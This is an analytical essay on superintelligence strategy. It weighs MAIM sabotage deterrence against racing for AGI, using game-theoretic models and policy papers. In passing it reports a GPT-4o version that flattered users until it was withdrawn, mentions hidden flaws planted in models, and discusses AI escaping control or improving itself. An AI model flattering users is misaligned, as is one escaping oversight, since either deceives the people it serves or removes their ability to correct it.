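A state can't sabotage a dangerous project if it doesn't know the project exists. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

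- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less money and hardware than comparable American models. Officials from two American administrations said it surprised them.
- A breakthrough might happen faster than spies can report it.
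- At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites, which gives an intelligence agency a great deal to watch.
- Spying that reveals how close a rival is to superintelligence can also reveal how to get there. The victim may take it for theft.

The United States and China also can't monitor each other equally well. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories are less secure and an open society is easier to spy on. Washington can learn a lot about finished Chinese systems from the many models that Chinese companies publish, but little about secret ones.

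Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early, but say any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They also think recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years, leaving time to respond, and that states should use inspections as well as spying.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the case for inspections is circular. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand transparency. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, so it needs the transparency first. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centres, but this would look a lot like blackmail. Two governments could also agree on inspections for other reasons, though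 they would then have less need of MAIM.

### The warning problem

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms, because real bids for dominance are probably rare among the projects that look suspicious. For example, if 50 of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, an agency that catches 80% of them will raise 40 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 projects, it will raise 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of its alarms will be correct, and it will still miss ten real bids.

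The agency could wait for a second source to agree before raising an alarm. If the sources are equally good and make mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| Sources that must agree | Real bids caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 64% | 77% |
| 3 | 51% | 96% |

Waiting for three sources nearly eliminates false alarms, but it would take longer and the agency would miss about half of the real bids. In practice the sources would rarely be independent, since the same large order of chips might mislead both a spy and a satellite analyst. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service.

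The result also depends heavily on the agency's initial suspicions. If only 1% of the projects were real bids, fewer than 8% of the single-source alarms would be correct, compared with 89% if half the projects were real bids. Two officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same report if only one of them already believed that the rival was racing. President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" gives Chinese analysts some reason to start by assuming that a large share of American projects are real bids.

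Even if only 30% of alarms reflect a real bid, a state has good reason to respond to one by asking questions, collecting more intelligence or preparing defences. Firing missiles makes sense only if the state thinks that defeat in the AI race would be far worse than war.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that recursion should trigger sabotage. They think a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without people would clearly justify disruption.

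Abecassis objects that this would be about as late as a state could react. A fleet that writes software for customers one day might do AI research the next, so little would separate acceptable use from forbidden use. If the recursion went quickly, rivals might not identify it in time. He also expects a laboratory to approach the line in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Moving the line back creates a different problem, because general improvements in AI's programming ability also make it better at AI research. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

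Events since then have made this problem look more serious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and say that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible. People still direct the work, so laboratories have not crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja drew. But a rival would have to judge from abroad when people were directing it in name only.

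Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Ambiguous threats can still influence behaviour, and governments can make them clearer through talks. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot one down, but probably flies them more cautiously because of the risk.

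These examples show that vague threats can work, but both concern behaviour that everyone already sees as hostile. A Russian pilot knows when he has entered another country's airspace, but an American company that lets AI take over a little more of its research each month may believe it is just doing business. It would have to learn that a foreign government considered what it was doing an attack.

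Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, and states would still have time to respond if a rival crossed the line. But states would have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI. He later co-wrote, with Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes halting dangerous advances by agreement.

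### Could a state carry out the threat?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr has since argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI development is still highly concentrated and poorly protected. This is a good point because sabotage doesn't have to be complete. An attacker that missed one nuclear launcher could lose a city, but a rival left with a few data centres would still have less computing power than before. A project that lost 80% of its compute would need about five times as long for the same training run.

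This advantage may not last. Developers could spread training over many sites or move it underground, although both would be slow and expensive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that better security might make AI projects resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore depends on the milder options, because without them a frightened state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

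A state also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training AI is a normal, legal activity, whereas firing missiles at a foreign company's buildings is not. They add that the target's own threats of retaliation might deter a state from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think opinions will change as governments learn what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence.

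Past attacks on nuclear programs are only partial evidence that threats of sabotage could stop a rival from gaining the lead. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

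A simple model shows why a state's willingness depends so much on what it fears. Suppose an alarm has a chance *q* of being correct and sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping the project. Losing the race would cost *L*. The sabotage has a chance *w* of starting a war that would cost *W*. Acting is then worthwhile if

*qsL* > *wW*.

The figures below are invented, with *W* at 400. The last two columns show how sure a state would have to be before it acted.

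| Response | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of war | Certainty needed if *L* is 100 | Certainty needed if *L* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 2% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Physical attack | 80% | 40% | Never worthwhile | 20% |

An alarm with a 30% chance of being correct would justify only covert sabotage if losing the race would be bad but bearable, but it would justify a physical attack if losing would be worse than war. MAIM assumes that states will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. This assumption makes threats of sabotage more believable, but it also makes a war over a false alarm much more likely.

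### What if sabotage only causes delay?

Developers can resume training from a saved copy of the model, so an attack may set them back only a little. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. He expects sabotage of AI hardware to be similarly limited, because the machines vary and their owners could switch them off after noticing an attack.

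Delay may not be enough to deter a government that expects an enormous prize. If superintelligence would be worth 20 times the cost of a bid for it, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to make the bid a bad one. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state also has little reason to stop voluntarily, because it would lose roughly as much by halting its project as it would if a rival wrecked it. It might even speed up, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it.

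An attack can also lead a rival to hide its work. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear effort and hid it better.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend time and money on protection, which would leave less for research. It might choose safer methods if those attracted less sabotage. And if it ignored every warning and kept hardening its project, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. This last inference is doubtful, because a government that strengthened its data centres after being attacked might only be trying to avoid another attack.

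The value of a delay depends on how much time separates the two sides. Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and its rival is 18 months away. Three successful attacks that each delayed the leader by two months would bring them level. If the leader then did the same to its rival, the gap would return to six months, but both sides would reach superintelligence six months later than they would have without sabotage. Abecassis reports that in the crisis games he has seen, mutual sabotage commonly slows both sides but stops neither. The extra months would still be worth having if researchers used them to make advanced AI safer.

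### Would the ladder prevent escalation or cause it?

Critics worry most that MAIM would turn a gradual rivalry into a permanent crisis. Each side would watch the other closely, knowing that it might have to attack at short notice. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold argues that a state that thinks it is close to superintelligence would expect an attack, so it would have a reason to disable its rival's sabotage forces first. The rival would know this and have a reason to act sooner. This is much the same trap as Schelling's burglar and householder, except that a software company could set it off by training a model.

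Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would replace disorderly pre-emption with something more predictable. They argue that states will fear superintelligence whatever anyone recommends, so it is better for them to prepare mild responses and explain them in advance. A government with no option between a diplomatic protest and a missile strike might choose the strike. Milder responses would also give both sides time to negotiate.

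This is a fair defence against critics who assume that states would otherwise stay calm. It is weaker against Mazarr, who proposes handling the same fear through pledges not to attack and measures to survive an attack. Governments that adopted MAIM would also give the other side new reasons to worry by building forces for sabotage, planning to use them early and leaving their own projects exposed.

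The escalation ladder is also in some tension with secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of failure alone would discourage a bid for dominance. But they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the rival may blame a software fault or the wrong country and miss the warning. To make the warning clear, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which gives the rival someone to retaliate against.

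In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash draw on older research on preventive war to ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see two reasons why this hasn't happened. Policymakers have found it hard to take superintelligence seriously, and they can't be sure that an attack would work. The first reason offers less protection as AI improves, and a government that has ignored the danger for years might become alarmed very quickly.

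### How likely is it to work?

Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument, using the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He breaks it into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

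Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. Even if it does, one side might later try to break out in secret.

In most of the remaining 75%, China either doesn't expect to be overpowered or doesn't manage to cause much delay. But the same figures give a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That wouldn't necessarily mean war, but it is the outcome that most worries MAIM's critics, and on these numbers it is only a little less likely than success.

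Delaney's percentages are personal estimates, and the three claims affect one another. China would be more willing to attack if it expected Washington to back down, and might not attack at all if it expected fierce retaliation. Small changes in the estimates also greatly affect the overall chance of success. Raising each estimate to 80% would double that chance to 51%, and lowering each to 50% would halve it to about 13%.

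He also separates the prediction from the question of whether MAIM would be good. Someone who thinks researchers have little chance of making superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept a risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war more than American dominance would not.

### Who would benefit?

At present MAIM would mainly restrain the United States, which is ahead. The proposal is American, but it would give Beijing something close to a veto over American superintelligence. That might appeal to Chinese leaders more than promises of restraint from Washington. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to keep competing, but Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Americans would give up the chance of a decisive advantage. They suggest that Washington could instead protect its projects, keep rivals uncertain about them and threaten massive retaliation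 for sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

China could also threaten American AI without attacking American territory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a Chinese blockade could interrupt the supply. China would suffer as well, but American export controls have already cut it off from many of the best chips, so it has less to lose. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

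Russia has more reason than China to choose sabotage, since it has little hope of catching up by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. The option of theft could therefore make war less likely. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argued that stealing a model's weights could also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft would help a country less if it lacked the computing power to run many copies of the stolen model.

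North Korea has capable hackers and nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation, so it could probably take part at the lower end of the ladder. A small country without nuclear weapons could do the same only if it were willing to risk a response it couldn't match. Such countries would have little say in setting the red lines, even though they would share the danger if someone else's superintelligence escaped control.

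### Sabotage and nuclear command

Spying on a commercial laboratory poses little direct danger to nuclear command and control. The danger grows as sabotage becomes more destructive and when its targets also have military uses. A data centre that trains AI models may also process military intelligence, and the power lines that supply it may serve a base or a communications centre. An attacker might not learn of these military uses until after the attack.

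The victim would also have to judge whether the attack was limited sabotage or the start of a general war, since such a war might well open with cyberattacks on electricity and computing. For example, American leaders might see, on a tense day, a 1% chance that China is about to start a general war and a 4% chance that it is about to sabotage American AI. They might also think that a war would begin with attacks on power supplies 80% of the time, and that sabotage would involve such attacks half the time. If the power then failed at several large data centres and they ruled out an accident, the chance that a general war had begun would rise to 29%. Limited sabotage would still be more likely, but few presidents would leave their nuclear forces at normal readiness when facing a 29% chance of general war.

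A missile attack would be worse because the United States would have so little time to interpret it. Warning satellites can't detect what kind of warhead a missile carries, and the Chinese missiles known to have the range to hit data centres in the eastern United States are built for nuclear weapons. A president might have to decide how to respond before anyone knew that the target was a data centre or that the warhead was conventional. China could announce its intentions beforehand, but Washington might not believe it, and the announcement would give the United States time to prepare.

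Sabotage could make either side more or less confident of its ability to retaliate. If it stopped a US project to locate China's mobile launchers, China's deterrent would be safer and Beijing would have less reason to plan for launch on warning. But the United States might depend on the damaged systems to defend its own networks, and could suspect that China was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. Tools that can disrupt a data centre's network might also work against a command network, so a large stock of them would worry a rival even if their owner intended them only for AI projects.

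MAIM might push governments towards automation too. If a recursion could succeed within weeks, a state might let software decide when a rival had crossed a red line. Arnold raises the possibility of sabotage plans that activate automatically. Such software could start a crisis in which people had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even though it wouldn't control the weapons itself.

Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American AI models, or claim to have done so, which could make Washington reluctant to trust AI with sensitive military work. That reluctance would usefully limit the use of AI in nuclear warning systems, but only if the Americans knew or suspected that something was wrong. Otherwise, they might install a damaged model in a nuclear warning system, where China would least want it to fail.

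## Does racing to close the gap make the trailing state safer?

A state that can't stop its rival's AI projects can try to catch up with them. Politicians like this strategy because it needs no cooperation from the rival and promises economic benefits. Racing makes the state safer only if the protection it gains by catching up outweighs the danger that a faster race creates for everyone, including the state.

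### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for an American race in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months might be enough.

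The Gulf War doesn't show how quickly a lead in AI models would turn into a lead in weapons, because the coalition already had its better equipment in service. Iraq also had no nuclear deterrent. But a government that saw even a modest chance of a defeat like Iraq's would have a strong reason to race.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems. A two-month lead would leave no time for that. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it and race to superintelligence before the other caught up.

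Aschenbrenner considers a neck-and-neck race most dangerous. This is a good argument for a leader to stay ahead, but it is also an argument against a trailing state catching up. If China closed the gap and created such a race, it would have less to fear from American coercion but more to fear from an AI disaster.

US policy is to win the AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes such a programme from the more common view in Washington that the United States should keep a general technological advantage. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is closer to the latter. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes the plan's reasoning: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".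 The plan covers infrastructure, regulation, skilled workers and innovation, while separate export controls slow China down.

The distinction matters less than it did in 2024, because American companies are now openly trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. A Chinese official would have trouble telling this commercial goal from a national race for superintelligence.

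### Would a faster race be less confusing?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps defends faster AI progress because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, which she considers the most dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, it might help prevent wars by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

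In a hypothetical case, an uncertain period of 20 years with a 3% risk of war each year carries a total risk of about 46%. If racing cuts the period to five years, the total falls to about 14%. But if racing also raises the yearly risk to 10%, the total is about 41%, and most of the benefit is gone.

Kreps assumes that rivals can follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of data centres. She accepts that a state that is open while its rival is secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. A race makes that disadvantage more serious, so states may speed up without the openness her argument depends on. Once AGI arrived, states would also be unsure how it was being used, for example in a secret program to find submarines.

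Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, but many forecasters now expect it much sooner. If it is only one to three years away, the period of uncertainty is already short, and racing to end it a few months earlier would bring all of the added danger for a small part of the benefit.

### Cutting corners

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues in the same collection that competition was already making companies careless by 2025. In 2023, some companies had held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks with a model before its release. Better testing methods explain part of the change, but companies were also releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, including a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. The safety policies of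 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

This evidence is about companies. A government might be more careful, but its project would probably be more secret, with fewer outsiders to find its mistakes. Some people inside the race seem to want a way to slow it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down and called for mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI published its account of how AI was speeding up its research.

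Brundage expects the consequences to get worse as armed forces adopt AI. He describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's 2010 "flash crash", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can step in. Like Mueller, he fears an attack by a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent. A racing state that neglects security can also lose its advantage, since rivals can steal its models and research.

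### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions, which make racing attractive, also make it extremely dangerous.

- **War.** A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this if the rival didn't understand superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race too close to leave any time for safety.
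- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To outrun every rival it would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as others. This would make a coup easier.

Spying makes it harder for a state to become safer by racing. Any lead the state gains disappears if its rival can steal the work, but a rival that can't steal it has more reason to attack.

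The argument is strongest against a leader that wants to dominate others. A trailing state could reply that it only wants to avoid domination, and that its rival has no reason to attack a state that is far behind. But both states face the same risk of losing control, and the risk of war grows as the trailing state catches up. Someone who expects AI's military benefits to arrive gradually can reject the argument, but would then have much less reason to race, because a state that was somewhat behind could still keep up militarily.

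Katzke and Futerman also show how a state can race even when it knows the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead.

Even so, the paper argues that mutual restraint is possible because both countries would prefer it to a race, a situation it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Restraint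 therefore requires less trust when a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

### Two RAND models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simple game to study when two countries would choose to race. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. Neither knows the other's choice. One country is certain to get AGI first and receives a benefit, *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, *c*, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

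Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* exceeds the left side, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other. With the invented figures below (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 30%), the game changes when *c* reaches 16.

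| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

Recognising the danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. When *c* is 30, neither country wants to accelerate first, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it gets 30 by accelerating and only 14 by holding back.

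Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far away and careful development pays well in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, provided it can detect cheating.

The faster country may earn more before AGI arrives, because customers want the newest models. Suppose accelerating alone brings in an extra 2 per round, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, the level of danger needed to make mutual restraint stable rises from 16 to 34. Ordinary commercial competition can therefore keep a race going even when the benefit of reaching AGI first doesn't justify it.

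The model is a poor fit for a trailing state because it treats the two countries as identical, with the same information and beliefs. It also assumes that the loser still benefits from AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy. Changing *B* from 20 to −100 would raise the threshold in the example from 16 to 40, so fear of domination makes racing attractive at much higher levels of danger.

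Root reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a 2026 model of the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage and grow more slowly. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

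The two RAND models differ on whether repeated dealings encourage restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country can punish a rival for accelerating by accelerating too. A wonder weapon could weaken that threat by leaving a country unable to retaliate in the next round. Repeated dealings are therefore more likely to encourage restraint while both countries are still secure.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, agrees that a high enough risk of disaster would make mutual restraint stable. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk above 10% is enough. One reader replied that victory might be as good as disaster is bad, or that ageing leaders might gamble on AI to extend their own lives. Either would raise the threshold, in the first case to 50%.

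In both this essay and Abraham and colleagues' model, a second racer adds no danger, so once one country is racing, the other might as well join in. That conclusion changes if each additional racer makes disaster more likely.

### What if every racer adds to the danger?

Suppose that winning the race raises a country's payoff by *s* and losing lowers it by *s*. Each country that races adds a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers both countries' payoffs by *C*. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, their payoffs don't change.

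A country that races alone gains *s* and faces an average loss of 0.1*C* from disaster, so racing is worthwhile if *s* > 0.1*C*. If its rival is already racing, holding back gives it −*s* − 0.1*C*. Joining in gives it an even chance of winning but doubles the risk, for an average of −0.2*C*. Racing is again better if *s* > 0.1*C*. In both cases, a country should race if

*C* < 10*s*.

Both countries will then race even though each would be better off if neither did. If *C* is above 10*s*, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

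Hardening can change whether the countries race by making defeat less harmful. Suppose that *s* starts at 10, so they race if the harm from a disaster would be less than 100. If both harden their networks, civilian services and nuclear forces so that the loser has less to fear and the winner less to gain, *s* might fall to 4, which lowers the threshold to 40. The table shows the average results if the harm from a disaster would be 60.

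| Choices | Before hardening (*s* = 10) | After both harden (*s* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, −16 for the other | −2 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Both race | −12 each | −12 each |

Whatever its rival does, each country gains 4 by racing before hardening and loses 2 by racing afterwards. The technology is still just as dangerous, but neither country has enough at stake to accept the danger.

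Hardening doesn't have this effect if only one country does it. Suppose the winner gains whatever the loser loses. The hardened country would lose only 4 if defeated but could still gain 10 by beating its exposed rival. With *C* at 60, it would keep racing, and the exposed country would be better off racing too. A leader that wants its rival to slow down therefore has a selfish reason to let the rival become more secure.

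A trailing state also has less than an even chance of winning. If its chance is *w* when both race, it should race against a rival that is already racing only if *C* is below 20*ws*.

| Trailing state's chance of winning | Highest *C* at which it should race if *s* is 10 | Highest *C* at which it should race if *s* is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 |
| 20% | 40 | 16 |
| 10% | 20 | 8 |

If a disaster has a payoff of −60 and *s* is 10, a state with a 20% chance of winning does worse on average by racing (−18) than by holding back (−16). The leader still gains by racing, so the trailing state can't rely on its own restraint to stop the race. It would do better to spend its money on reducing what it would lose if defeated.

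These results depend heavily on the 10% figure. At even odds, a government that thinks each racer adds only a 1% chance of disaster would race unless *C* was above 100*s*. A small project far behind might add very little danger. The game also leaves out benefits that catching up halfway could bring, such as better cyber defences. It supports moderate investment in AI much better than it supports an all-out attempt to win.

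### Does a lead compound or fade?

Racing looks more urgent if a small lead will soon become too large to close. The best evidence that this might happen comes from companies using AI in their own research. OpenAI, for example, reported in September 2026 that AI was speeding up its research.

How much AI speeds up research overall depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The speedup could therefore stay fairly modest for a while and then grow very quickly, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, held it back.

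Some forecasters have brought forward their dates for this kind of automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the arrival date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update shortened the group's forecasts only slightly, but its authors were somewhat more confident in them.

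A leader that speeds up its research by automating it won't necessarily get further ahead, because a follower can automate its research too and copy what works. Downloadable Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones this year, even as American companies automated more of their research. This is fairly good evidence against a runaway lead so far, but it covers only released models. The gap in capability can also grow while the time lag stays the same, because AI improves more in a few months when progress is faster.

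Whether the lag itself grows depends on how quickly the leader pulls away and how quickly the follower copies it. Suppose the leader gains an extra *a* months each year, while copying removes a fraction *b* of the existing lead. The lead then settles at

*a* / *b*.

If the leader gains two months a year and copying removes half of the lead each year, the lead settles at four months. If automated research raises the yearly gain to 12 months, the lead settles at two years. Better security at the leader's laboratories could also double the lead by halving the rate of copying. A trailing state that relies on catching up should therefore worry about losing access to the leader's ideas as well as the leader's speed.

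A long lead in AI models might still have limited effects outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which people and organisations can change limits how quickly AI affects the economy.

Their view is compatible with very rapid automation of AI research. A laboratory could develop a much better model in months while the army took years to reorganise around it. A trailing state would then have time to respond to most military changes, but much less for cyberattacks. This favours putting money into cyber defence before trying to match the leader in everything.

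### Following closely and using AI widely

A trailing state can choose to follow close behind the leader, which lets it avoid paying for many failed experiments and learn from the leader's accidents. Abraham and colleagues accept that a second-mover advantage could change the choices in their game. Following may also be safe enough if armed forces take longer to field a weapon than the follower takes to catch up.

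China has done well at this with far less computing power than the United States. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China could compete by building faster and stealing American algorithms. He noted that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He also thought that if American companies protected their algorithms, these could soon give them as much of an advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Chinese companies have since made important advances of their own, so theft explains at most part of their progress.

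Following a leader works less well if the leader keeps its best models private, because the follower can't train on their outputs or see what they can do. The follower may also lack the chips to use a method it has learned. Smaller countries can follow only in a weaker sense, by downloading models that others choose to publish.

A state could concentrate on using good models widely instead of chasing the best one. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five American races with China, including races to adopt AI in national security organisations, to adopt it in the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. CNAS (2025) expects the greatest long-term benefits to go to countries that put inventions into widespread use. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes preparing for a long effort to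 adopt AI instead of a short race to AGI.

Many observers think China has already chosen this course. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan as saying China is running "a different kind of race". Harvard D3, a digital technology institute, says China's strategy is to put AI into factories, robots and logistics. However, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the US Senate in 2023 that China was far from being a scientific superpower when judged by its ability to spread technology through its economy. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, warned that looking only at inventions hides this weakness.

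Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that Beijing puts adoption first but occasionally produces a large model to keep Americans focused on the frontier. If so, the United States could be racing for a frontier lead that Beijing is not mainly pursuing. The best response also depends on how hard it is to catch up. A country can spend less on the frontier and more on adoption if catching up is easy, but if it is hard, a country that neglects the frontier may not be able to return to it.

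Adopting AI across the economy usually threatens a rival less than racing to build superintelligence, because making car factories more efficient doesn't help anyone find missile submarines. It also gives a country practical experience that it couldn't get in a laboratory. However, a country that runs its hospitals, banks and power grid on AI gives a stronger rival more to attack. It would have to keep backups and manual controls, which would reduce the savings from using AI. Wide adoption in the armed forces could also frighten a rival as much as a better model would.

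### Racing and nuclear command

An AI model starts to endanger the systems that carry nuclear warnings or launch orders when a government uses it to break into a rival's systems or installs it in its own. Training a better model doesn't affect these systems, but a state that is racing has less time to test the model before using it in either of these ways.

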